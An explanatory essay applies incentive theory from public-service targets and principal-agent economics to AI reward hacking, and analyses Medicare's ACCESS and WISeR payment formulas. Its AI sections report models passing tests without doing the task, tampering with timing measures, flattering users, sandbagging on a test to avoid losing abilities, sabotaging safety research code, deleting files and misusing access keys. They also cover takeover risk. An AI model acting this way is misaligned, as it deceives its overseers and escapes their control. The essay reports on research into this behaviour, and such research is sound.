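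The evidence on heart failure is even less reassuring than the evidence on heart attacks. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) found that deaths rose among white patients with heart failure but were stable for pneumonia. It is also open to question whether the programme achieved its main aim of reducing readmissions. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (Ziedan and Kaestner, 2021) reassessed the earlier evidence that it did.

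### Tests, cheating and job training

In schools, researchers can compare a test that carries rewards with one that does not. Daniel Koretz and colleagues did this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), using an American school district that put strong pressure on schools to raise scores. When the district replaced its old test with a new one, average maths scores in the third grade (about age 8) dropped by half a school year. Four years later, scores on the new test had recovered. The researchers then gave some pupils the old test, and those pupils scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had when it counted.

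Much of the apparent progress was therefore familiarity with a particular test. But even when a high-stakes test exaggerates progress, some of it can be real. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) studied the 2002 federal law that required every state to test pupils and penalise failing schools. They used states that already had such systems as a comparison, because the law changed much less there.

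"The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement" found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations on a national test that has no consequences for schools. That is enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The paper found no gain in reading.

A few teachers responded by cheating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test records from Chicago for classes that had suspicious patterns of answers and whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and more often when the incentives were stronger. When the district later retested some classes, the suspect ones lost most of their gains. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept theirs, so some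 of the large gains were real.

Payment by results has tempted private companies to game the measure too. One of Campbell's examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where contractors earned money for each pupil's gain on a test. They taught pupils the answers to questions on the test.

From the 1980s, the American government funded local agencies to train poor jobseekers and paid them bonuses that depended partly on how many trainees had jobs on the day they left the programme. The agencies had some choice over when to record a trainee's exit. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies timed these exits to increase their bonuses. This also made the training less effective.

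### Which responses have AI systems shown?

In these cases, services responded to targets in five ways: they really improved, neglected what nobody measured, selected easy cases, relabelled events so that they counted differently, or falsified the record. Several of these responses often happen together. The four-hour target, for example, saved lives but also filled wards with patients who hardly needed to be there.

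| Response | Public service example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Fewer deaths after emergency visits | Better programming and mathematics |
| Neglect of what is unmeasured | Delayed eye appointments | Pleasing or persuasive answers that are no more correct |
| Selection of easy cases | Bypass surgery shifting to healthier patients | Developers publishing only their best results, with little evidence about agents |
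| Relabelling | Timing of exits from job training | Mostly done by the people who define the count |
| Falsification | Test cheating in Chicago | Passing tests without doing the task |

Targets often produce real improvement in AI. Rewarding models for correct answers and working programs has made them much better at mathematics and programming, which is why developers accept the side effects.

The best-documented side effects also come from programming, where a model is usually rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a model in training learned to make the tests pass without writing a working program. As with the cheating in Chicago, the score rose without any improvement in the achievement it stands for.

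METR, which evaluates AI models, measured how often models gamed their scoring in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that the model could see how the research tasks were scored. In one case, the model was asked to make a program faster but instead changed how the time was measured, much as some ambulance services had "corrected" their response times.

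The rate also depends on whether the reward can be earned honestly. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions, and a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Because the model had no honest way to pass, that figure would be a poor estimate of how often models cheat on ordinary work.

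Training an AI model can also fail to improve qualities that a grader cannot see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on the judgements of people who had limited time to check each answer. After training, people were more likely to approve the models' answers, but the answers were no more accurate. On a reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points.

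In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and the ratings did not measure whether it was good for them.

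Koretz's comparison of old and new tests also has a close equivalent in AI. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular maths test. Some models did worse on the new problems, a sign that they had learned the old ones, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

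There is much less evidence that AI agents select easy cases. In training, an agent normally has to attempt whatever task it gets. Developers, however, can choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public ranking site before releasing Llama 4. The best of that many scores is partly due to luck. An agent that can pass benefit claims to an official could avoid difficult cases, as a surgeon can, but published studies of reward hacking have concentrated on programming.

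Relabelling is also hard to find among agents, perhaps because few of them keep the official records of their own work. In the American phone services, officials decided that a caller who never reached an employee could count as "served".

Soviet factory managers also held back output. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a wise director, according to a saying quoted by Bevan and Hood, exceeded the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. An AI system in ordinary training has no comparable reason to hold back, because a higher score now does not make the next reward harder to earn. But in *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, Apollo Research (2024) gave models a document stating that a high arithmetic score would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Several models then did worse on the test than they could have. Apollo set up that conflict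 deliberately, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

Bevan and Hood feared that gaming would spread, because honest managers would see others rewarded for it and copy them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that bad behaviour also spread within a single model, from cheating on tasks to situations that had nothing to do with the reward. They gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it tried to sabotage AI safety research code 12 per cent of the time when asked to work on it.

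When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of its other bad behaviour disappeared. None of the hospital studies tested anything similar, so we don't know whether a manager who learns to adjust a waiting list becomes less honest about other things.

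## How strongly should an imperfect measure be rewarded?

England's four-hour target saved lives, but it also led hospitals to admit patients who hardly needed it. When a measure does both good and harm, someone has to decide how strongly to reward it. Economists have worked out how large the reward should be under simplified assumptions. AI researchers often cite their results as a warning against optimising a flawed measure too hard, but the standard economic argument relies on a burden that human workers bear and AI systems do not.

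### Why a salary can beat a bonus

Economists call the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. In older theory, the principal should pay for results, with weaker bonuses where results depend on luck. This did not explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of performance.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) addresses this question by modeling an agent with more than one task. For example, a teacher has to teach basic skills, which tests can measure, and encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which tests mostly can't. A bonus for test scores makes her work harder at teaching basic skills, but it also draws her time away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

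Their clearest example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he takes care, and a careless job is worthless however quickly he does it. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and he will divide them between speed and care as the owner asks because he has no preference himself. The owner should offer no bonus for speed, because with any bonus, each hour of care would cost the builder money and he would put all his hours into speed.

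The result is extreme because the builder has no preference between the tasks, so even a tiny bonus decides which one he works on. In less extreme cases some bonus is worth paying, but it should be smaller the harder the other tasks are to measure. It should be larger if the tasks help each other, for example if pupils who have basic skills are easier to teach to reason.

The argument also holds only if people do some good work without extra pay. If the builder did nothing unless he was paid extra for it, a fixed fee would get the owner neither speed nor care.

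### Finding the best reward

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple model, drawing on work by the economist George Baker, that gives an exact answer. Suppose a benefits official can do two things: work through claims (a₁) and help claimants find missing evidence (a₂). The true value of the work and the measured performance, leaving out luck, are

true value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ = f·a

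measured performance = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ = g·a

Here f is the true value of each action and g is its effect on the measure. The official's effort has a personal cost of ½(a₁² + a₂²), and the office pays a salary plus b for each point of measured performance. The official maximises b(g·a) minus the cost of effort, which gives a = bg.

The net benefit to the office and the official together is the true value minus the cost of effort, or b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where |g|² is g₁² + g₂². It is highest when

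b = f·g / |g|²

Suppose working through claims and helping claimants are each worth 1 per unit, so f = (1, 1), and the measure is the number of claims closed. Working through claims raises the measure by 1 per unit. Helping claimants lowers it by 0.5 per unit, because their claims stay open longer, so g = (1, −0.5). Then f·g = 0.5 and |g|² = 1.25, so the best b is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

| Reward strength b | Work on claims | Help for claimants | True value | Cost of effort | Net benefit |
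|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

Negative help means the official puts effort into discouraging claimants, perhaps by setting impossible deadlines. A full-strength reward is worse than no reward.

Even the best reward for this measure yields a net benefit of only 0.1. If the office could pay for true value directly, the official would choose one unit of each action and the net benefit would be 1. Changing the measure helps far more than adjusting the reward. If the office left out claims that were waiting for evidence, helping would no longer lower the score and g would be (1, 0). The best b would then rise to 1 and the net benefit to 0.5.

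Gibbons gives two reasons to keep b small. The first is scale. If a measure moves a lot when little of value has happened, the reward per point should be small. The second is poor alignment, measured by the angle between f and g. That angle is about 72 degrees in the example, and at 90 degrees the measure would be useless as a basis for pay.

Baker used the model to show why a measure shouldn't be judged by its correlation with the goal, as it often is. A firm's profits and its share price both rise in a boom, so they can be highly correlated, but a manager paid on this year's profits may still neglect the long run. Similarly, the number of claims an office closes and the number of people it pays on time may both rise when it hires staff, but you can't infer from that correlation what an official would do to earn a bonus for closing claims.

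Strong rewards work well when the measure covers nearly everything that matters. Gibbons cites a car windscreen company whose output rose after it switched from salaries to payment per windscreen fitted. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of car dealership managers and found that firms appeared to base the main bonus on the best available measure, judged by its risk, distortion and openness to manipulation.

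### What changes when the agent is a machine

In the table, true value never falls as the reward gets stronger, and it is highest, at 0.5, at full strength. The net benefit becomes negative only because the official's effort is unpleasant and the office has to pay enough to make up for it.

Unlike an employer, an AI developer doesn't have to compensate the agent for work it would rather not do, although running it uses electricity and computer time. We can therefore picture training as moving the agent's behaviour a distance t in the direction that raises the measure, so that a = tg. True value is then t(f·g), or 0.5t in the example. At t = 100 the agent discourages many claimants, but it also processes so many claims that true value is still positive.

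In this linear model, a measure with f·g above zero never does harm, however strongly it is optimised, while one with f·g below zero does harm from the first step, so the designer never has a reason to start optimising and then stop. The warning against strong optimisation needs a further premise, and there are two good candidates.

### Goals that compete for resources

The first is that improving what is measured eventually uses up something the other goals need. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. A constraint stops all the attributes from rising at once.

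Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are hard to measure.

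Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises the first two at the expense of the others, all four reach 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. If it continues until variety and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1. The reward rises throughout, but the designers end up worse off than when they started.

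Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that optimising an objective that leaves out some attributes will, given long enough, make things arbitrarily bad, whichever attributes it rewards. They assume that extra gains in each attribute eventually bring too little benefit to justify the losses in the others, and that at least one unrewarded attribute can become bad enough.

Both conditions matter. In the example, if variety and well-being could not fall below 4, the system would have to stop at a total of about 19.7, still better than the start. An office with idle staff can also speed up decisions without neglecting anyone, so early gains from a new target may be entirely real. The danger is greatest for an agent that controls a fixed budget or a fixed number of staff hours. It is smaller for a chatbot that explains a rule, since a clearer explanation need not be less accurate.

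They also show two ways to avoid the problem in their model. The first is for the robot to leave the unrewarded attributes exactly as they were, so that any gain in the reward is a true gain. But this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of those attributes. The second is for the person to keep changing the objective to include whatever currently matters most. This works if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

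### Measures that fail at the extremes

The second premise is that a measure can follow the goal closely in ordinary cases and diverge from it in extreme ones. Suppose an agent drafts decisions on benefit claims, and an automatic grader scores each draft. For 999 drafts in 1,000, the score equals the draft's true value, which averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The remaining draft exploits a bug in the grader and scores 100, but is worthless. Across all drafts, the correlation between score and value is about 0.95, which most statisticians would consider excellent.

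Now let the developer generate many drafts and keep the one with the highest score.

| Drafts generated | Chance that the winner exploits the bug | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 65 |
| 100 | 10% | 68 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 30 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0 |

Moderate selection improves the drafts, but strong selection ruins them because it searches so widely that a rare error in the grader is almost certain to turn up. This happens even though no resource is running out.

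Developers often limit this by penalising drift, meaning any change in the model's behaviour from where it started. The training algorithm then maximises

average score − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to each possible answer. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores.

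Suppose, for simplicity, that every honest draft scores 50 and that the odds of exploiting the bug start at 1 to 999. The model exploits the bug in about 1 per cent of drafts when β is 20, 13 per cent when β is 10 and 96 per cent when β is 5. A modest change in the penalty can therefore make a usable agent useless, and the developer may not know at what value of β this happens.

A drift penalty has some of the same effect on the agent as the burden of effort has on the official. If the penalty in the earlier model were ½β|a|², the agent would choose a = g/β, so 1/β would take the place of b. But drift, unlike the official's effort, is not a real loss in itself, so the penalty is useful only if drifting too far does harm for some other reason, such as competing goals or a grader that fails at the extremes.

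The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. With β at 20, training multiplies the probability of an honest draft, relative to one that scores 10 points lower, by only 1.6, compared with 7.4 when β is 5. The penalty also does not remove faults that were already common in the starting model, such as flattering users.

### What the theorems on reward hacking prove

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy reward as hackable if a change in behavior can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and as unhackable if no change can do this.

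The measure of claims closed fails this demanding standard, even though pushing along g always did good. One unit of work on claims and no help has a true value of 1 and a measured value of 1. With 1.5 units of work and −1 unit of help, the measured value rises to 2 but the true value falls to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if a change in behavior that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that hardly any useful proxy meets this standard if the agent can behave in any way at all, including choosing at random between actions. The proxy must then rank every way of behaving exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. Other proxies can be unhackable when the agent has only a limited set of options. The definition covers only whether a harmful change in behavior is possible, not how likely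 training is to find one or how much damage would follow.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask theory to AI and reach a stronger conclusion. They argue that any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover, whatever training method its developers use. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited.

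They also introduce a number, λ, which they call the alignment gap. The agent cares only about its evaluation when λ is 1 and fully shares its designer's goals when λ is 0. It gives each unmeasured quality 1 − λ times the weight the designer would.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of computing effort to split between two equally important qualities, accuracy and clarity, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only accuracy, at its correct weight, and λ is 0.5. The ideal split is 50 units each, but the agent spends 80 on accuracy and 20 on clarity, which leaves total quality about 5 per cent below the best possible. If λ were 1, the agent would spend nothing on clarity, and the loss would be 29 per cent.

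The theorem compares the agent with a perfect one, so it does not show that training on the evaluation made anything worse. The conclusion is also partly assumed, because Wang and Huang require λ to be above zero, which means the agent is misaligned to some degree from the start. They consider it undeniable that an agent responds to its evaluation, since training would otherwise be pointless. But an agent could respond during training and come to share its designer's goals as a result.

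A bigger problem is the paper's claim that a single overall score must lose almost all the information about quality because it covers only one dimension. A single score can depend on everything that matters. If the designer values accuracy plus clarity, and the grader's score is accuracy plus clarity, an agent that maximises the score does exactly what the designer wants. The proof depends on some qualities getting no weight in the evaluation, not on the number of scores. Graders do miss things in practice, so the conclusion is plausible, but it is less inevitable than the paper's title implies.

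Wang and Huang also argue that giving agents more tools makes the problem worse, because tools can interact in pairs. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools create 210. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and 48 per cent with 20. This warning is fair for agents that search records, calculate payments and send letters. But one check on the final payment can detect mistakes in many of those interactions, and some pairs of tools hardly matter.

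Wang and Huang's last claim is a conjecture that they say they have not proved. A sufficiently capable agent might find it easier to weaken the evaluation than to do better work, for example by producing output too complicated for the grader to assess. Beyond that level of capability, making the agent more capable could make its results worse.

### From weak measures to loss of control

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar progression in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first half, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and what they cannot measure slowly loses out. One of his examples, reducing reported crimes instead of preventing crime, could come from a police force. In the second half, training also produces systems that seek influence because it helps them score well. These systems eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

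Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, gave a more urgent version in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, also reports him saying that models can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

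The timescale has changed most. The 2019 essay called the first kind of failure slow-rolling. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said in the lectures that the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that better graders and fixes for reward hacks should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

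The probabilities are one expert's judgement, and multitask theory cannot confirm them. The theory explains why effort moves towards what is measured, but a benefits agent can neglect claimants without wanting power. The second half of Christiano's argument depends on what goals training produces, and the economists' models take goals as given.

### Contracts with gaps

People manage to work together under incomplete instructions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation, because nobody can foresee them all, writing them down takes a lot of work, and some things that matter cannot be verified. They conclude that flawed rewards are normal and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

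They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker paid per box would walk around it. Her contract doesn't cover vases either, but law and custom fill the gap, so she knows that breaking one would be wrong and that she could lose money, her job or her reputation.

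Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can consult these outside norms in a similar way. They don't recommend giving a machine a fixed list of values, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, the vase hardly matters if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies.

Part of this now looks easier than in 2018, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people expect each other to behave and can usually explain why a worker should avoid the vase. But a model that can explain a norm doesn't always follow it. In the programming tests described earlier, models often passed by ignoring plainly worded instructions.

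### Work that nobody can check

Public administration has long relied on norms because much of its work is hard to measure. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what staff do and whether they can observe the results.

| Type of agency | Work observable? | Results observable? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection, pension payments |
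| Procedural | Yes | No | Mental hospitals, armies in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | Armies at war |
| Coping | No | No | Schools, police patrols |

Targets suit production agencies best. A pensions office, for example, can count payments and check whether they are correct. In a procedural agency, managers can make staff follow the rules without knowing whether the rules do any good. A craft agency can judge staff by results and let them choose their methods. In a coping agency, neither enforcing rules nor judging results works well, and managers tend to rely on whatever they can count or react to complaints.

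One organisation can contain several types. America's Social Security Administration can check a pension payment, but it did not know whether callers to its automated phone line had got any help.

Where managers can't check the work, they often depend on professionals. Wilson defined professionals as people who get important rewards from a group outside the agency whose members share their training and a code of conduct. A doctor in a state hospital wants the respect of other doctors, who can recognise careless treatment that a manager would miss. She has also spent years in training, and she can lose her licence.

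Norms of this kind let an employer pay a salary and still get good work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument requires. But they don't always withstand pressure. Some surgeons turned away the sickest patients when New York published death rates, and some Chicago teachers changed their pupils' test answers. Professions also protect their own members, and a shared code can preserve a bad practice for decades.

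### Can training produce professional norms?

AI developers have tried to produce something similar by training models to have a good character or follow written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then uses such principles to judge which of two answers is better, and those judgements become a training reward.

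In Wang and Huang's terms, this is an attempt to reduce λ. The potential benefit is large because an agent that shares the designer's goals does better on every unmeasured quality, while a new check improves only what it covers. Good character could also guide an agent in situations nobody foresaw, as the worker's common sense did with the vase.

The comparison with a profession is weak in one important respect, because a doctor's standards come mostly from training and colleagues, before her hospital's bonus scheme, whereas a model's character comes from the same kind of process as its other habits. If a grader judges whether the model's answers follow the principles, following them becomes another measured quality, and the model may learn to look principled to the grader. Later training for high scores on other tasks can also weaken what the model learned from the principles.

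In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, bad behaviour spread beyond the programming tasks, which suggests that a poor reward can damage a model's character in general. But telling the model that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread, so developers have some control over what a model learns from a flawed reward, even before they fix it.

Current models do not look much like reliable professionals. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes a fairly general tendency for models to try to seem to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. On hard tasks, models have also deleted files and used access keys they were not supposed to use. The author calls the diagnosis speculative and had personally seen only a little of the file deletion and misuse of keys.

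Checking a model's character is difficult too. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves when it is being evaluated with how it behaves when it isn't. That comparison fails if the agent can recognise a test disguised as ordinary work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, discusses the highest-stakes version of the problem, where developers can safely test a system only in situations where bad behaviour would do little harm, and have to hope that good behaviour carries over to the rest.

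Developers have some advantages over a hospital manager. They can record every step an agent takes, which removes one of the obstacles in Wilson's coping agencies, although a complete transcript of a lesson still doesn't show whether the lesson was good. They can also give the agent the same case a hundred times with small changes. But a fault in a model affects every claim its copies handle, not just the claims handled by one careless official.

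For now, trained character is a useful supplement, but it can't justify a strong reward on a poor measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two remedies that don't depend on character. The first is to restrict what the agent can do. They point out that employers limit outside activities most tightly where performance is hard to measure, because a rule can partly replace a bonus. For an AI agent, this means fewer tools and permissions on tasks where nobody can judge the results well.

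The second is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A benefits office could train an agent to calculate payments and reward it strongly for accuracy, since a program can check the sums. A salaried official, who gains nothing by ending a conversation early, would judge whether a frightened claimant has understood a letter. Splitting the job fails if the two tasks cannot be separated, for example if the official needs to hear the claimant's story to know which income figures are wrong.

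## What are AI-based services under public contracts paid to achieve?

In 2026, the US agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began two programmes that pay companies, many of which use AI, under its published formulas. ACCESS pays for improvements in patients' health, and WISeR pays for refusing requests for treatment.

A payment formula determines what a company earns, but the company decides what to train its software to do. For example, a company that earns money when patients' blood pressure falls might train its coaching chatbot on users' ratings, and one that earns money from refusals might train a model only to predict whether a request meets Medicare's rules. The formula still affects the AI indirectly, through managers' decisions about which version to keep and how to use its output.

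### Paying for healthier patients

Medicare usually pays for each visit or procedure, which works poorly for apps and remote monitors. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* instead offers a fixed sum for looking after a patient for 12 months, and payment of the full amount depends on results. The company chooses its methods. One of CMS's examples is a programme of AI-guided exercises that a physical therapist oversees. ACCESS started on 5 July 2026 and will run for ten years.

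Patients enrol in one or more of four tracks. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the payments and targets until the end of 2027.

| Track | First year | Later years | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart and metabolic risk, such as high blood pressure | $360 | $180 | Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) below 130 or down by 15; targets for weight and, where relevant, cholesterol and blood sugar |
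| Diabetes, kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 | Similar, with a different blood sugar target for diabetes |
| Chronic muscle or joint pain | $180 | None | Better function on a questionnaire, such as 8 points out of 100 for the lower back; pain no more than 2 points worse out of 10 |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 | Depression score down by 5 or anxiety score down by 4 if it started at 10 or more; otherwise a final score below 10 |

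A patient counts as a success only if the company reports every required measure on time and the patient meets every target. Most targets depend on where the patient started. Someone whose systolic pressure is 160 needs to reach only 145, although the clinical goal is below 130. CMS chose this design to give companies less reason to avoid patients who are far from healthy.

The company must report starting values within 60 days of enrolment, or the patient leaves the programme. It then reports every 70 to 110 days and files final results by day 425. It can file them up to 90 days before the year ends in the first two tracks, and up to 180 days before in the others. If the company files a success and the patient later gets worse, the success still counts.

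### One company near the threshold

A company earns the full amount if at least half of its patients meet all their targets. Below that, the payment falls in proportion to the share who do, but never to less than half the full amount. If 40 per cent of patients meet all their targets, for example, the company gets 80 per cent of the full amount.

Suppose a company looks after 200 patients in the first track for their whole first year. Medicare pays 80 per cent of the $360, which is $288 per patient, or $57,600 in total. Patients owe the rest, which the company can waive. CMS pays $24 per patient each month until it has paid half of Medicare's share, then holds back the other half until it has the results.

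| Patients who meet all targets | Share of full payment | Medicare pays |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (20%) | 50% | $28,800 |
| 98 (49%) | 98% | $56,448 |
| 100 (50%) | 100% | $57,600 |
| 102 (51%) | 100% | $57,600 |
| 160 (80%) | 100% | $57,600 |

Missing the threshold by two patients costs the company only $1,152, so it has little reason to falsify a result or two to reach it. The problem arises further from the threshold, because each success from the 51st to the 100th adds $576 and the others add nothing. The company has no financial reason to help a 101st patient if it expects to reach 100, or to try harder if it expects to stay below 50.

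CMS also plans to publish each company's risk-adjusted results and can expel companies that fall short. It had intended to raise the threshold after a company's first year, but has kept it at 50 per cent for everyone until the end of 2027.

A second deduction can apply when patients start certain kinds of care elsewhere for the same condition. For example, a patient in the pain track might have another physical therapist assess her back. If fewer than 90 per cent of patients go without such care, the payment falls in proportion, by up to a quarter. Tracking this is useful because a patient who looks for help elsewhere may not be getting it from the company. But the deduction also gives the company a reason to talk patients out of seeking other care.

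CMS applies only the larger of the two deductions. Suppose 98 of the 200 patients meet their targets and 30 get substitute care. The outcome deduction is 2 per cent and the substitute-care deduction is 5.6 per cent, so the company gets $54,400. If three more patients missed their targets, the company would still get the same amount.

### What the ACCESS formula leaves out

The payment is the same however many targets a patient has to meet. Suppose a patient has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each difficult target, independently of the others. A patient with three such targets would meet them all only 34 per cent of the time. Companies can advertise directly to patients, so they could select easy cases by seeking people whose only condition is high blood pressure. They gain less by losing touch with difficult patients after enrolment, because people who drop out still count as failures.

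The formula compares each patient's first and last blood pressure readings without accounting for changes that would have happened anyway. Blood pressure fluctuates, and people may be more likely to enrol after a high reading. If a patient's systolic pressure varies between 140 and 156 all year, a first reading of 156 and a last reading of 141 meet the target even though the patient's underlying blood pressure has not changed. Companies also have several months to file final results, which gives them some choice over which reading to submit.

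Drugs and laboratory tests are also outside the formula because Medicare pays for them separately. A company could meet a cholesterol target by prescribing an expensive drug without reducing its own payment. That may be good medicine, but one aim of ACCESS is to reduce Medicare's spending. CMS says it will look for signs of overtreatment and can remove companies that persist.

There are no outcome data yet. Under the reporting rules, companies can't file final results before January 2027 for the pain and mental health tracks, or before April 2027 for the other two. Until then, nobody can tell how hard it is to get half of the patients to their targets.

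### Paying for refused requests

WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, known as prior authorisation. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

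A private company in each state does both kinds of review, using AI or similar technology along with clinicians. CMS gives the programme four aims: less inappropriate treatment, lower spending, faster decisions and less paperwork for doctors. But a company earns money only when it refuses something. For each refusal that stands, it gets

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

For prior authorisation, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) defines B as the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when it approved the same treatment, including most other services billed with it. When the patient has already had the treatment, B is based on the actual claim.

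The discount, d, is the share of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) explains that these contractors would have made some of the savings anyway. If they rejected 3 per cent of such claims, the company's credit falls by 3 per cent. The discount is a rough estimate of what would have happened without the company, and ACCESS has no such estimate.

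The last term, q, is 100 per cent for a quality score of 85 or more, 95 per cent for 60 to 84, and 90 per cent for anything lower. The score reflects accuracy and timeliness, and is based partly on audits of whether decisions follow Medicare's rules.

The formula does not subtract the cost of the treatment the patient gets instead. If Medicare refuses a $10,000 procedure and then spends $4,000 on painkillers and other treatment, it has saved $6,000, but it pays the company as if it had saved $9,700. CMS planned to monitor whether patients turned to alternatives such as surgery and what happened to their health, but it does not count either when calculating the saving it pays for.

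### What a wrongful refusal earns

Suppose a patient is entitled to a treatment for which B is $10,000 and d is 3 per cent. If the company approves the request, as it should, it earns nothing and must cover the cost of its review. If it refuses, and its quality score is in the top band, it can earn $10,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $2,425.

| What happens after the wrongful refusal | What the company keeps |
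|---|---|
| The doctor and patient give up | $2,425 |
| The doctor asks again within 120 days and the company approves | Nothing |
| The doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | Nothing, and it must repay any money already received |
| The doctor asks again after 120 days and the company approves | Apparently $2,425 |

The last row follows from the guide's definition of a new request. CMS treats a request made after 120 days as new, so approving it does not cancel the earlier refusal. If the company refused again, it could earn a second payment.

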